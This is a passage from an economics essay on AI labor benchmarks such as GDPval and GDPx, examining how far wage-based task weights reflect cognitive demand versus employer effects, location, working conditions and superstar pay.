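Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) describes a February 2026 test in which a staff member asked AI agents to do three tasks from their own job. One was to move a finished article from Google Docs to a newsletter and a website, which normally takes about two hours of tedious work. The best attempt copied the main text into the newsletter but invented the footnotes. Agents have improved a great deal since then, but the example shows how a task can matter more than its labor cost suggests. Two hours is a small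 part of the labor in a researched article, but nobody can read the article until this step is done.

The same month, Brand and Burnham reviewed the Remote Labor Index, APEX-Agents and GDPval. They concluded that even high scores wouldn't show that AI could automate whole jobs, although they expected progress on the benchmarks to correlate with usefulness. Each benchmark gives the AI system a fixed request and grades what it produces. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index also supply only the information the task requires. APEX-Agents adds duplicate and irrelevant files, but its tasks are still separate from the policies and strategy of a real company.

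At the time, the best scores were 4% on the Remote Labor Index, 30% on APEX-Agents and 74% on GDPval (counting ties with human experts). Some of these scores probably understated what the models could do. The first Remote Labor Index runs had a one-hour limit, and agents working in a Linux environment couldn't use Photoshop. GDPval's score was already high, yet Epoch AI's newsletter described AI's economic effects as muted.

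Brand and Burnham thought that very high scores would change professional work much as coding agents had changed programming. People would do less of the work by hand and spend more time planning, delegating and checking. This matters for labor cost as well as capability. The price of a report covers the hours spent producing it, but usually not the earlier conversations in which a manager worked out what the report should be about. A model could therefore complete every priced task in an occupation, and employers might still pay a good part of the occupation's wages.

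### Wages after automation

Automation also changes hourly rates, and it can raise or lower them. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson (2026) apply the framework of their 2025 paper *Expertise*, which treats an occupation as a bundle of tasks that require different amounts of expertise. Pay rises when machines take over the tasks that almost anyone could do, because the remaining job is more specialized and fewer people qualify for it. If machines take over the expert tasks instead, more people can do what remains and pay falls. *Expertise* found both patterns in four decades of American data.

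Suppose 100 people work in an occupation at $40 an hour, and AI takes over its most expert tasks. Pay falls to $30 and employment grows to 140. The occupation's wage bill rises from $4,000 to $4,200 an hour. A benchmark that selects occupations by wage bill is then slightly more likely to include it, while one that selects by hourly rate is less likely to, even though both use current wages.

Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, model these effects together for the years up to 2030. In their model, as AI takes over cognitive work, displaced workers look for jobs in other occupations, and wages, employment and labor's share of income change. Their scenarios include an extreme one, but in the modest one AI adds less than half a percentage point to GDP growth by 2030, so weights from 2026 might remain usable for some time. Autor and Thompson go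 further and describe a possible future in which cheaper and more capable machines strip human expertise of its economic value. Weights based on wages at that time would be close to zero for expert work, however much output depended on it.

Benchmark builders can avoid some of this by fixing the weights in a base year, as Davidson's takeoff model does. But the score then gradually becomes a measure of what the work used to cost, and a firm needs current prices to decide what to automate.

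### Payrolls and AI revenue

The research firm SemiAnalysis objects to any weighting by the existing economy. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) predict that the first trillion dollars of AI revenue will come mainly from sectors where the most advanced models bring high returns. They therefore consider it "a mistake" to build a general benchmark from shares of GDP or O\*NET's list of occupations. Their benchmark covers 11 domains, including chip design, cybersecurity, quantitative trading and AI systems that improve themselves. They deliberately leave out government, real estate and insurance.

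The leaderboard for SemiAnalysis' *GDPx* lists 206 tasks from 14 data companies. In early November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, at 12.0%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 10.9% and GPT-6 Astra at 9.6%. Nearly every model scored zero in finance and law, and safety filters lowered some models' results in cybersecurity, biology and alignment. Kan and colleagues wanted tasks that leading models usually fail, so the 12% isn't an estimate of how much paid work in these fields AI can do.

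Under equal weighting, each of the 11 domains would carry about 9% of the total score, whatever its payroll. Alignment research would count as much as software engineering, which employs far more people. Equal weighting may suit someone who wants to track the most advanced uses of AI, but it doesn't measure labor cost. It doesn't follow from the prediction about revenue either, because a benchmark meant to track revenue would give more weight to the domains where its builders expected more revenue.

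The case against GDP shares also rests on a forecast. If most of the first trillion dollars comes from routine office work across the economy, the industries that GDPx leaves out will prove important. Even if the forecast is correct, revenue is not the same as labor savings. When a firm pays $5 for AI work that replaces $200 of labor, the AI company earns $5 and the firm saves $195. An insurer that automated its claims department this way would save a lot of labor but add little to AI revenue.

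## How closely pay follows cognitive demand

People with stronger measured skills earn more on average, and occupations that require more thinking tend to pay more. Both facts support using pay as a guide to cognitive demand. But skill explains only a small part of the differences in individual pay, which also depends on the employer, the country and other factors unrelated to how hard the work is.

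### Skill and pay among individuals

The OECD's Survey of Adult Skills tests people's numeracy, literacy and problem solving, and asks what they earn. In an OECD chapter from 2026, Lassébie, Navarro-Palau and Tusz analyzed the 2022–2023 wave, which covers 31 countries and economies. On average across the participating OECD members, people who score one standard deviation (58 points) higher in numeracy earn 11% more per hour than others with the same schooling, experience and family background.

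Eric Hanushek and colleagues found a larger figure, 18%, in *Returns to Skills around the World* (2015), which used the survey's first wave. Much of the difference probably comes from schooling. Unlike the 11% estimate, the 18% isn't adjusted for years of education, so it includes some of the reward for staying in school.

How much of the variation in pay this explains depends on how unequal wages are. Economists usually work with the natural logarithm of pay, because equal distances on a log scale are equal percentage differences. If log hourly wages have a standard deviation of 0.5, which is plausible for a rich country, the share of the variation that goes with numeracy is

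(ln 1.11 / 0.5)² ≈ 0.04

or about 4%. The same calculation with 18% gives 11%.

Research on intelligence tests points to a similar range. *Intelligence and socioeconomic success* (Strenze, 2015) combined results from many studies that tested people and later recorded how they had done in life. Squaring each correlation between test scores and later success gives the share of variation in success that the scores explain.

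| Outcome | Correlation with intelligence | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Education | 0.56 | 31% |
| Occupation | 0.43 | 18% |
| Income, mostly within single organizations or occupational groups | 0.27 | 7% |
| Income, general population | 0.20 | 4% |

The 0.27 comes from another research team's meta-analysis, which Strenze reports alongside the general-population figure.

Intelligence is still one of the better predictors of income, because nothing predicts income very well. Intelligence and parental income each have a correlation of 0.20 with income, and education has a correlation of only 0.29. In most of the studies that Strenze reviews, intelligence predicts success even after researchers account for family background, so having well-off parents can't be the whole explanation. Annual income also depends on hours worked and varies from year to year, so the correlation with hourly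 pay could be higher than 0.20.

The figure for occupation is more than twice the one for income. Researchers usually measure occupational attainment by the job's standing, of which pay is only one part. Ability is therefore more closely related to the kind of work people do than to what they earn for it. The relationship between ability and pay may also weaken at high incomes. *More intelligent individuals earn more money overall* (Hedrih, 2023) describes Swedish military test data in which the highest earners all had similar ability.

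All these studies measure the worker's skill, whereas the first link between pay and capability concerns the demands of the work. These can differ, as when a mathematician drives a taxi, but Lassébie and colleagues offer some evidence that they usually match. When they compare people in the same occupation and in similar jobs and firms, the wage difference for one standard deviation of numeracy falls from 11% to 7%, and occupation accounts for most of the fall. Some of the reward for numeracy therefore comes from getting into better-paid occupations, as we would expect if those occupations need more of it. The remaining 7% is a difference between people classified in the same occupation, so a benchmark that uses occupational medians can't capture it.

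The reward for the same skill also varies widely between countries. In the 2022–2023 data, one standard deviation of numeracy goes with 5% higher wages in Korea and 23% higher wages in Estonia. Numeracy is unlikely to make more than four times as much difference to the work itself in Estonia. Lassébie and colleagues find that rewards are generally larger where wages are more unequal, and suggest that employers there have more freedom to set pay. Hanushek, Schwerdt and colleagues (2016) compared 32 countries in *Coping with Change* and found larger rewards in economies that had recently grown faster.

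Returns can also change over time without any change in the tasks. The pay advantage from an extra 3.1 years of schooling fell by 2.2 percentage points between the two waves of the OECD survey, while the advantage from numeracy hardly changed. An older study that Lassébie and colleagues cite found that cognitive skills had a 30% to 50% larger effect on US wages in the 1980s than in the 2000s.

### Skill and pay between occupations

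*Occupations* that demand more thinking appear to pay more. This is the relevant relationship for benchmarks such as GDPval, which take their hourly rates from occupational medians. Michael Handel, a sociologist who reviewed O\*NET, found that its ratings generally correlate sensibly with wages, although he also found gaps, duplication and vaguely worded questions. *The Requirements of Jobs* (Gittleman, Monaco and Nestoriak, 2016) uses early data from a separate Bureau of Labor Statistics survey of the educational, cognitive and physical requirements of jobs. Researchers can use surveys like this one to check O\*NET's ratings.

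Another way to measure an occupation's complexity is to average the intelligence scores of the people in it. Zisman and Ganzach (2023), in *Occupational Intelligence as a Measure of Occupational Complexity*, found that this average correlates highly with measures based on occupational analysts' judgments. This makes it less likely that the analysts merely assumed that prestigious jobs are complex. The correlation isn't conclusive, though, because employers who require a degree will end up with high-scoring staff even if the work doesn't need them.

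Dey and Loewenstein (2019), in *On Job Requirements, Skill, and Wages*, predicted occupational wages from O\*NET with a regression tree. This method splits occupations into two groups by the job requirement that best separates high wages from low ones, then keeps splitting each group the same way. They ended up with 15 large groups of occupations with similar wages and requirements. This is good evidence that pay and job requirements are related, but weaker evidence about cognitive demand, because the requirements were selected for how well they predict wages, whether or not they involve thinking.

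A strong relationship between occupations is compatible with a weak one between people. Suppose a is the share of the variation in ability that lies between occupations, and b is the same share for log pay. The overall correlation between ability and pay is then

r = √(a × b) × r(between) + √((1 − a) × (1 − b)) × r(within)

where r(between) is the correlation of occupational averages, counting each occupation by its number of workers, and r(within) is the correlation among people in the same occupation.

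*More than general intelligence*, a study of cognitive abilities and social class, cites estimates that over 20% of the variation in IQ lies between occupations. An illustrative calculation can combine 20% for ability with three invented inputs: a third of the variation in pay lies between occupations, r(between) is 0.7, and r(within) is 0.1. The overall correlation is then 0.25, which falls between Strenze's two correlations for income. Ability would explain 49% of the variation in average pay between occupations but only about 6% of the variation in pay between individuals.

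It is more reasonable to treat pay as a measure of cognitive demand when a benchmark uses occupational averages than when it uses individual earnings, because averaging removes much of the effect of individual luck and bargaining. But averaging also removes every difference in difficulty within an occupation, and in this example it still leaves half the pay differences between occupations unexplained.

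### What else is in a wage

A simple way to organize the other influences is to write the logarithm of hourly pay as a sum:

ln(pay) = skill + working conditions + employer and rents + credentials and entry barriers + location + remainder

A rent is pay above what is needed to keep someone in the job. The remainder is everything else, including discrimination, bargaining, luck and data errors. Since the terms are logarithms, adding them multiplies their effects on pay. If two equally skilled bookkeepers do the same reconciliation, but one works for a firm that pays 20% more and lives in a city where pay is 30% higher, that bookkeeper's hourly rate is 1.2 × 1.3 = 1.56 times the other's. A price-weighted score would give the better-paid bookkeeper's reconciliation 56% more weight.

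The other terms in the equation often rise with skill, because skilled people tend to work for better-paying employers and hold more credentials. Pay therefore predicts skill better than it would if those terms were unrelated to skill and only added noise to wage weights, but differences in pay also overstate differences in skill. A partner who earns ten times as much per hour as a postdoc may well be the more skilled of the two at demanding work, but it doesn't follow from the equation that the partner is ten times as skilled.

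The components of a wage can be hard to separate, because each worker has only one wage at a time. A benchmark builder who wants to subtract the irrelevant components before weighting tasks will get the most useful evidence from people who keep the same skills when they change employers or countries.

### Worker and employer effects

In *High Wage Workers and High Wage Firms* (1999), John Abowd, Francis Kramarz and David Margolis used the pay histories of more than a million French workers to separate what people earn because of who they are from what they earn because of where they work. Their model, which economists call AKM, is

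ln(payᵢₜ) = αᵢ + ψⱼ + βxᵢₜ + εᵢₜ

for person i, who works for employer j in year t. The worker effect αᵢ is the part of pay that a person keeps in every job, and the employer effect ψⱼ is the part that an employer pays to everyone. The x stands for things that change over time, such as experience, and ε is the unexplained part.

If someone moves from employer A to employer B, αᵢ is the same before and after, so it cancels out when we subtract the old pay from the new:

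change in ln(pay) = ψ(B) − ψ(A) + change in βx + change in ε

Suppose three accountants move from employer A to employer B and, after allowing for their extra experience, get raises of 15%, 20% and 25%. Economists using the model would estimate that B pays about 20% more than A for the same people. They can then estimate the worker effects by comparing the pay of colleagues at the same employer. They can only compare employers that job changers connect, directly or through a chain of other firms.

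The method would go wrong if people moved mainly when their own value had just jumped, because it would attribute the jump to the new employer. David Card, Jörg Heining and Patrick Kline tested for this in West German data in 2013. People who moved to better-paying employers gained about as much as people lost when they moved the other way. Differences in what employers pay explain this better than sudden changes in the workers do.

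Jae Song and colleagues applied the method to American Social Security records in *Firming Up Inequality* (2019). For 2007 to 2013, worker effects accounted for about half the variation in log annual earnings and employer effects for about 9%. About another 10% came from sorting, the tendency of high-earning workers to work at high-paying firms. Because the study uses annual earnings, a person who always works long hours has a higher worker effect even at an ordinary hourly rate.

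The 9% may be too high. At many firms, only a few workers join or leave, and if one of them gets a lucky raise, the model wrongly attributes it to the firm. Stéphane Bonhomme and colleagues showed in 2023 that this bias is severe in American and European data. Correcting it reduces the estimated employer effects and increases the estimated role of sorting.

The large worker effects suggest that pay depends mostly on the person, but this doesn't by itself support wage weights. The worker effect αᵢ contains everything that follows a person from job to job, including a medical license, a famous university, a talent for negotiation, and the person's sex and race. It also contains the occupation, unless the person changes it. Given Strenze's 4% to 7% for intelligence, much of the worker effect may come from things other than cognitive ability.

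Employer effects matter most when a task price comes from one person's pay. A national median covers thousands of employers, so one firm's high pay makes little difference. But employer effects still influence the median when people in an occupation work mainly for high-paying firms. Two occupations with equally demanding work can have different medians because one is common in banking and the other in education.

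### The place premium

Pay differs far less between employers than between countries. In *The Place Premium* (2008), Michael Clemens, Claudio Montenegro and Lant Pritchett compared wages in the United States with wages in 42 poorer countries. They matched workers by country of birth, country of education, years of schooling, experience, sex and whether they lived in a city.

Migrants may differ from those who stay behind in ways the data don't capture, such as ambition, so Clemens and his coauthors used several methods to correct for this. For Bolivia, the median country, they estimated that a worker of the same underlying productivity would earn 2.7 times as much in the United States, after adjusting for prices. For Nigeria the ratio was 8.4. Border restrictions allow such gaps to last by preventing most people who would gain from moving from doing so.

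Pay can differ between countries for work of the same cognitive demand. If an accountant prepared the same kind of spreadsheet in La Paz and then in Houston, a benchmark that mixed prices from both places would give the Houston spreadsheet almost three times the weight.

Existing benchmarks contain an even larger gap. An hour of work costs about $3 in OmegaUse-OfficeVal. For the 220 GDPval tasks in their cost analysis, Patwardhan and colleagues report an average of 404 minutes and $361, or about $54 an hour. That is 18 times as much. (The GDPval rate is approximate. Another summary of the same 220 tasks gives means that imply $42, and the full set implies $45.)

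Location accounts for only some of this difference, because the jobs also differ. Zhou and colleagues collected Chinese office tasks suited to junior workers, assistants or interns, while GDPval's tasks come from experienced American professionals. Zhou and colleagues also converted yuan at the market exchange rate, although a dollar's worth of yuan buys roughly twice as much in China as a dollar does in the United States. Adjusting for that would cut the gap to a factor of about 9. A place premium like Bolivia's would then leave a factor of about 3 for seniority, occupation and everything else, while one like Nigeria's would leave almost nothing. Neither premium is an estimate for China, but the difference between these results shows how much the unexplained gap depends on the premium used.

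Trained, paid workers had a good deal of trouble with the Chinese tasks, even though the tasks were priced at $3 an hour. For each task, Zhou and colleagues took the best submission from the junior workers who had done it. These submissions averaged 27.79 points out of 100, and on 29% of the tasks even the best one scored zero. The grading is strict, since a file that fails a single usability check gets no points.

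### When women enter an occupation

Occupations with a larger share of women pay less than others that require similar education and skill. There are two main explanations. Under the devaluation view, employers and society value work less because women do it. Under the queuing view, employers prefer to hire men, men take the better-paid jobs, and women get the ones that already pay badly.

Wages from a single year can't distinguish between these explanations, because both predict low pay in mostly female occupations. Asaf Levanon, Paula England and Paul Allison therefore followed occupations through the US censuses from 1950 to 2000 in *Occupational Feminization and Pay* (2009). They tested whether a rise in the share of women came before a fall in relative pay, or the other way round. Comparing each occupation with itself over time also removed the effect of characteristics that didn't change.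 They found substantial evidence that the arrival of women lowered pay, and very little that low pay drew women in.

Two years earlier, however, England and Allison had studied the question with Lawrence Wu, using annual survey data for 1983 to 2001, and found little sign of an effect in either direction. The fifty years of census data include the decades when women entered the workforce in the largest numbers, so the effect may have been stronger then or may take more time to appear. An occupation's tasks can also change over that time, and censuses don't record how hard those tasks are.

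If Levanon, England and Allison are right, a task can lose wage weight without becoming easier. Suppose an occupation's relative pay falls by 15% as more women join it, while its work stays the same. Each hour of that work then counts 15% less in a price-weighted score. A benchmark builder who picks occupations by wage bill may also drop the occupation if it was already near the cutoff.

### A wage belongs to a job

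Even a wage that reflected only skill would be the price of a whole job, which combines tasks that each use several skills. In *The Importance of Bundling in a Gorman-Lancaster Model of Earnings* (1987), James Heckman and José Scheinkman show that industries can keep paying different amounts for the same skill, because workers can't sell their mathematical ability to one employer and their charm to another during the same hour.

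Suppose research and finance pay the following amounts for each unit of skill that a worker supplies in an hour.

| Industry | Unit of analysis | Unit of persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Research | $5 | $1 |
| Finance | $4 | $5 |

Rosa can supply 9 units of analysis and 1 of persuasion, so she earns $46 an hour in research and would earn $41 in finance. Quentin can supply 4 units of analysis and 6 of persuasion, so he earns $46 in finance and would earn $26 in research. They earn the same wage, yet Rosa's work involves more than twice as much analysis. Neither wants to switch industries, although the two industries pay different prices for each skill. Quentin would earn $50 if he could sell each skill separately in the industry that pays more for it. Heckman and Scheinkman used American earnings data to test whether skills have the same price across sectors, and rejected that hypothesis.

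Autor and Handel (2009), in *Putting Tasks to the Test*, asked a representative sample of workers about the cognitive, interpersonal and physical tasks in their own jobs. The answers varied substantially both within and between occupations, and they predicted pay in both cases. This supports the link between pay and the content of work, but an occupation's median wage hides differences in tasks that affect pay.

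Autor and Handel explain these patterns with a Roy model, in which people choose the occupation that best rewards their particular mix of abilities. Comparing the wages of people who do more or less of a task therefore doesn't reveal the price of that task. People who do a lot of data analysis are mostly good at it and have picked a job that pays for it, so someone else who took on the same task might not gain as much pay. Dey and Loewenstein likewise treat an occupation as a bundle of skills and tasks that employers can't separate, and predict wages from the whole bundle.

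Benchmark builders have to separate them anyway when they multiply a task's hours by an occupation's hourly rate. Suppose an accountant spends 30 hours a week on routine entries, which a clerk would do for $25 an hour, and 10 hours on tax questions for which a specialist would charge $100. If the accountant's pay is the average of these rates, it is

(30 × $25 + 10 × $100) / 40 = $43.75 an hour

A benchmark would use $43.75 for both kinds of work, which is 75% above the going rate for the entries and less than half the going rate for the tax questions.

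Prices for individual freelance jobs, like those in the Remote Labor Index and UpBench, avoid some of this averaging because the client pays for a particular piece of work. But a freelance project can still contain many tasks. A $2,000 payment for an animated video, for example, covers the script, the drawing, the sound and several rounds of tedious exporting, and nobody has to divide the money among them.

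## Pay that compensates for working conditions

Employers usually have to pay extra to fill an unpleasant job and can pay less to fill a pleasant one. Economists call this difference a compensating differential. It can make wages differ between two jobs that require the same knowledge and judgment.

### From Adam Smith to the marginal worker

In *Inequalities Arising from the Nature of the Employments Themselves*, part of *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Adam Smith gave five reasons why occupations pay differently: how agreeable the work is, how difficult and expensive it is to learn, how steady it is, how much trust it involves and how likely people are to succeed at it. Only the difficulty of learning the work comes close to cognitive demand.

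In some of Smith's examples, easier work pays better. Masons and bricklayers earned one and a half times to twice as much as common laborers, although he thought no skilled trade was easier to learn. The extra pay made up for work lost to frost, rain and gaps between customers. House carpenters usually earned somewhat less per day, though Smith considered their work more ingenious. Goldsmiths earned more than craftsmen who were much more ingenious, because customers had to trust them with precious materials.

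The economist Sherwin Rosen set out the modern version of this theory in "The Theory of Equalizing Differences" (1986). In its simplest case, which Williams (2015) explains in the lecture notes *Equalizing wage differentials*, all workers are equally productive and every job is either clean or dirty. Each worker has their own Z, the extra pay that would make a dirty job as attractive to them as a clean one. If dirty jobs pay Δw more, workers whose Z is below Δw take them and the rest choose clean jobs.

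Firms make a similar choice. Cleaning up the workplace costs a firm B per worker in lost output, so it stays dirty and pays the premium if B is greater than Δw. Pay adjusts until the number of people who want dirty jobs equals the number of dirty jobs:

G(Δw) = 1 − F(Δw)

Here G(Δw) is the share of workers whose Z is below Δw, and F(Δw) is the share of firms whose B is below Δw.

The premium has to be just large enough to attract the last worker needed, whom economists call the marginal worker. Suppose that, of ten workers, the first would need an extra $1 an hour to take a dirty job, the second $2, and so on up to $10. If there are four dirty jobs, the premium must be $4, and the worker who would have accepted $1 also gets $4. If there are eight, the premium must be $8. It has doubled even though the work and the workers' abilities are the same.

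Long hours can have the same effect on office jobs. Suppose two financial analysts write the same kind of forecast, which takes each of them 10 hours. The first works 40 hours a week at $40 an hour. The second works 50 hours, and the employer has to pay time and a half for the last 10 to make the job equally attractive. The second analyst therefore earns $2,200 a week, or $44 an hour. But a benchmark builder who divides the annual salary by the standard 2,080-hour working year gets $55 an hour.

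| How the builder calculates the rate | Price of first forecast | Price of second forecast | Second forecast's share of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary divided by actual hours | $400 | $440 | 52% |
| Salary divided by 2,080 hours | $400 | $550 | 58% |

The compensation for long hours raises the weight of the second forecast by 10%, and using the wrong number of hours raises it by another 25%. A model that can write only the second forecast would therefore score 58%, while a model that can write only the first would score 42%, although the two tasks are equally demanding.

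### An experiment on schedules and home working

Mas and Pallais (2017), in *Valuing Alternative Work Arrangements*, measured what people would pay for better conditions by adding a choice to the application form for real jobs. They advertised in 68 American metropolitan areas for call center staff to conduct telephone surveys. About 7,000 applicants chose between two descriptions of the same type of work.

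In the main comparisons, one job was on site from nine to five, Monday to Friday, and the other had a different schedule or location. Mas and Pallais randomly varied the difference in hourly pay between the two jobs, up to $5, and counted how many applicants chose each job at each difference. About a quarter of applicants were inattentive to the job descriptions, and Mas and Pallais corrected their estimates for this.

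| Condition | Average value, as a share of pay |
|---|---|
| Setting one's own schedule | 3% |
| Option to work from home | 8% |
| Avoiding a noon-to-8 pm schedule | 14% |
| Avoiding weekend work | 19% |
| Avoiding a schedule that the employer sets a week ahead | 20% |

Applicants varied widely in how much they valued these conditions. About 60% placed no value on setting their own schedule, while a quarter would have given up at least 14% of their pay to work from home. In a separate comparison, 55% accepted a 50-hour week with time and a half for the last ten hours, so the rate in the analyst example is close to what the typical applicant required.

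Because the marginal worker determines the pay differential, it can vary widely with the share of jobs that offer a condition, even if workers' preferences stay the same. About 10% of hourly workers had a formal arrangement to work from home. If the people who valued it most held those jobs, the marginal worker would give up 21% of pay for it. By the same estimates, the discount would be 8% if half of all jobs offered home working, and about 1% if three quarters did. The wage weight of a telephone interview conducted from home would therefore rise as home working spread, even though the interview stayed the same.

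Mas and Pallais also gave applicants six quantitative questions, ranging from simple multiplication to basic algebra. The scores had no detectable relationship with the applicants' choices, so people who accept less pay for better conditions aren't necessarily less able. But the jobs paid up to $19 an hour and the applicants all faced similar wages, so the experiment couldn't show whether people who could earn much more would give up more of their potential pay for good conditions.

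### Why wage comparisons often find the opposite

In ordinary wage data, workers with better conditions often earn more. Mas and Pallais analyzed government survey data from 2001 and 2004, adjusting for education, age, region and other characteristics. Hourly workers with a formal arrangement to work from home earned about 16% more than those without one, whereas the experiment implies they would earn 21% less. Across all workers, those with irregular schedules earned about 7% less, although most people would want extra pay to work one.

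One likely reason is that more able workers get both better pay and better conditions. Suppose a pleasant job pays any given person 10% less than an unpleasant one. Helen could earn $50 an hour in the unpleasant job or $45 in the pleasant one, and Joe could earn $30 or $27. Helen takes the pleasant job because she can afford to, while Joe takes the unpleasant one because he needs the extra $3. An economist who sees only the jobs they chose would compare $45 with $30 and conclude that pleasant work pays 50% more.

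The same problem can be written as an equation:

ln(pay) = α + γ × unpleasantness + δ × ability + other factors

The theory predicts that γ is positive. If the economist has no measure of ability, however, a simple comparison estimates

γ + δ × cov(unpleasantness, ability) / var(unpleasantness)

The covariance is negative when abler people have more pleasant jobs. If it is large enough, the whole estimate becomes negative.

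In *Equalizing Differences in the Labor Market* (1980), Brown tried to remove this bias by following young men as they changed jobs, which cancels out fixed ability, as in the AKM model. Many of the estimates still had the wrong sign, and Brown concluded that the data didn't support unmeasured worker quality as the explanation.

But comparisons over time have problems too. Williams notes that Brown had to assign each worker the average conditions of an occupation, and that such errors matter more when researchers study changes. Lavetti's (2023) literature review, *Compensating Wage Differentials in Labor Markets*, finds that following workers over time reduced the bias from unmeasured skill but revealed that other biases were important. Some markets may also lack these differentials, since Lang and Majumdar show that they need not appear when workers can't move freely to the jobs they prefer.

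Changes in the law give clearer evidence that the differentials exist. Williams describes Price Fishback and Shawn Kantor's study of 1910s laws that required employers to compensate injured workers. Wages fell in coal mining and lumber milling after states passed these laws, and the data were consistent with workers paying for the whole benefit through lower wages. Wages fell much less in the unionized building trades.

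If more able workers usually have better conditions, compensating differentials distort wage weights less than in Smith's example of the bricklayers. Helen's work still gets more weight than Joe's, which is right if her job is more demanding. Her pay is 1.5 times his, but it would be 1.67 times his if they did the same job, so the weights understate the difference in what they can do.

National evidence supports the same conclusion. In *The Value of Working Conditions in the United States*, Maestas, Mullen and colleagues (2023) studied a much broader set of conditions than the call-center experiment did. They asked people to choose between hypothetical jobs with different pay and conditions, and checked the answers against actual job choices. Counting the value of these conditions often widened the gaps between workers of different education, age and race, and increased measured inequality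 overall.

Good conditions therefore tend to add to the advantages of better-educated workers rather than offset them, so a broad ranking of occupations by pay can still follow cognitive demand fairly well. The problem is greater among jobs that require similar skill. The two analysts are equally able, so a difference in conditions is enough to rank one forecast above the other.

### Evidence from job moves and job offers

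Sorkin (2017), in *Ranking Firms Using Revealed Preference*, estimated the value of working conditions from workers' moves between employers, without having to list the conditions. Suppose employer A pays 15% more than employer B, but three people move from A to B for every one who moves from B to A. If layoffs and differences in recruiting don't explain this, workers must prefer something else about B, and part of A's higher pay compensates its workers for going without it. If people mostly moved to A instead, its higher pay would look like a rent.

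In an earlier version of the study, which used American data on 1.5 million firms and 100 million workers, Sorkin found that compensating differentials account for over half of the variation in earnings that comes from differences between employers. Song and colleagues attribute 9% of all variation in annual earnings to employer effects. Together, these estimates suggest that about 5% of all variation is compensation for conditions at particular employers. This excludes conditions that come with an occupation, such as a surgeon's nights on call. These conditions matter more for a benchmark that uses occupational medians.

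Lamadon, Lise and colleagues (2025) also found a large role for conditions. In their model, aspects of jobs other than pay account for half of the wage differences a given worker faces. Workers agreed about which firms paid the most but disagreed about which they preferred to work for. An employer's wage premium therefore can't be split into fixed prices for each condition that apply to every worker.

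The most relevant evidence for computer-based work comes from *Home Sweet Home* (Cullen, Pakzad-Hurson and Perez-Truglia, 2025), which used the job offers and choices of over 3,000 people in the American tech sector. On average, they would give up 25% of their compensation for an otherwise identical job that was hybrid or fully remote instead of in person. This is three to five times earlier estimates, and Cullen and colleagues attribute part of the gap to differences in method.

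Cullen and colleagues expected employers to take advantage of this by paying remote workers less, but found that pay was similar. According to UCLA Anderson Review, they compared jobs within 4,352 groups. The jobs in each group had the same company, title, experience level and location, and at least one was remote and one in-person. The average offer was worth about $239,000 a year, so a 25% discount would have been about $60,000. The researchers suggest that employers may not be setting pay optimally, or that different kinds of workers may choose remote and in-person jobs.

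If a remote engineer and an office engineer at the same company earn the same for the same work, wage weights count their tasks equally, as a measure of cognitive demand should. But a comparison within companies and job titles can't show whether occupations that allow remote work pay less than similar occupations that don't.

### Which conditions matter for digital tasks

Tests of digital work leave out mining and bricklaying, but the occupational wages they use can still include compensation for physical conditions. GDPval, for example, includes registered nurses, whose wages have to attract people to a job that involves heavy lifting and exposure to infections. If those conditions add 10% to nurses' pay, they also add 10% to the price of a written care plan, although writing the plan involves neither.

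Other conditions are part of computer work itself, including long hours, evening deadlines, commuting, tedium and uncertain income. In the representative survey that Mas and Pallais ran alongside their experiment, people would give up about 7% of pay for the option to work from home when the commute was 10 minutes each way, and 15% when it was 40 minutes.

Freelancers, like Smith's masons, have to charge more per hour to make up for time without work. A freelancer who finds only 25 hours of paid work in a 40-hour week has to charge $64 an hour to match an employee who earns $40 an hour for all 40 hours. A wage-weighted benchmark would then give the freelancer's tasks 60% more weight than the employee's. Other influences on pay can hide this premium, since an hour of freelance work in the Remote Labor Index costs less than half as much as an hour of work in GDPval.

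Most of these conditions, such as a long commute or work at night or on Sundays, don't make a task harder for AI. Tedium is a partial exception, because a long repetitive task gives a model more chances to make a mistake. But people want extra pay for such work because it bores them, and the size of that premium doesn't necessarily match the model's error rate.

Smith thought physicians and lawyers earned more partly because people trusted them with their health and fortunes. An AI system that did this work would also have to be dependable, and dependability is part of capability. A benchmark that grades one attempt at each task can't measure dependability well, however heavily it weights the task by price.

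Extra pay for bad conditions belongs in a measure of labor cost. When an employer replaces a weekend support shift with software, it saves the weekend premium along with the rest of the wage.

These premiums are also small compared with other differences in hourly rates. In the American half of $OneMillion-Bench, the rate for healthcare is 4.2 times the rate for natural science. Even three 25% premiums, each for a different bad condition, would only about double a worker's pay. Working conditions can change the order of tasks with similar rates, but they are unlikely to explain why a law partner earns ten times as much per hour as a postdoc.

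## Superstar pay and rents at the top

Superstar pay and rents can produce much larger pay gaps than working conditions do, mainly near the top of the pay scale. Superstar pay arises when a large market or firm turns small differences in talent into very high pay. Rents are pay beyond what would keep the worker in the job, and they can exist without any difference in talent.

### Small talent gaps and large pay gaps

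The economist Sherwin Rosen described superstar pay in "The Economics of Superstars" (1981). The Minneapolis Fed's *Perfectly competitive superstars* quotes his starting observations that top performers have very large incomes and earn far more than second-rank performers, although most consumers would notice only minor differences between the two.

Superstar pay arises when one person can serve a huge market at little extra cost and buyers can't make up for lower quality with greater quantity. As the economist Felix Koenig told the American Economic Association, two mediocre comedians are much less rewarding than one good show. If a million people each buy one recording of a sonata, and the best pianist's recording costs no more than the second best's, nearly all of them will buy the best. The second-best pianist may therefore sell almost nothing despite playing almost as well.

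In office work, the amount of money at stake can have the same effect as a large audience. A careful lawyer might reduce the chance of a ruinous mistake in a contract by 0.01 percentage points. If the contract is for a $1 million sale and the mistake would cost the whole amount, the extra care is worth $100. In a $1 billion merger, it is worth $100,000. The merger client would pay far more for this lawyer, even if the two contracts were equally hard to read.

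*Why Has CEO Pay Increased So Much?* (Gabaix and Landier, 2008) applies this idea to chief executives. In the main version of its model, an executive's talent raises a firm's value by a percentage, so the same talent is worth more dollars at a larger firm. If hiring Ada instead of Ben would raise any firm's value by 0.01%, a $100 billion firm would gain $10 million by hiring her, and a $10 billion firm would gain $1 million. The larger firm can therefore outbid the smaller one and hire Ada. Across the market, the most talented executive goes to the largest firm, the next most talented to the second largest, and so on.

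The larger firm has to pay Ada at least $1 million more than Ben earns, because otherwise the smaller firm would hire her away. It would never pay more than $10 million extra. When there are many firms and each is only slightly larger than the next, this range shrinks to almost a single figure. For two neighbors in the ranking,

difference in pay = C × firm size × difference in talent

where C converts talent into a percentage effect on the firm's value. Adding up these differences from the bottom of the ranking gives each executive's pay.

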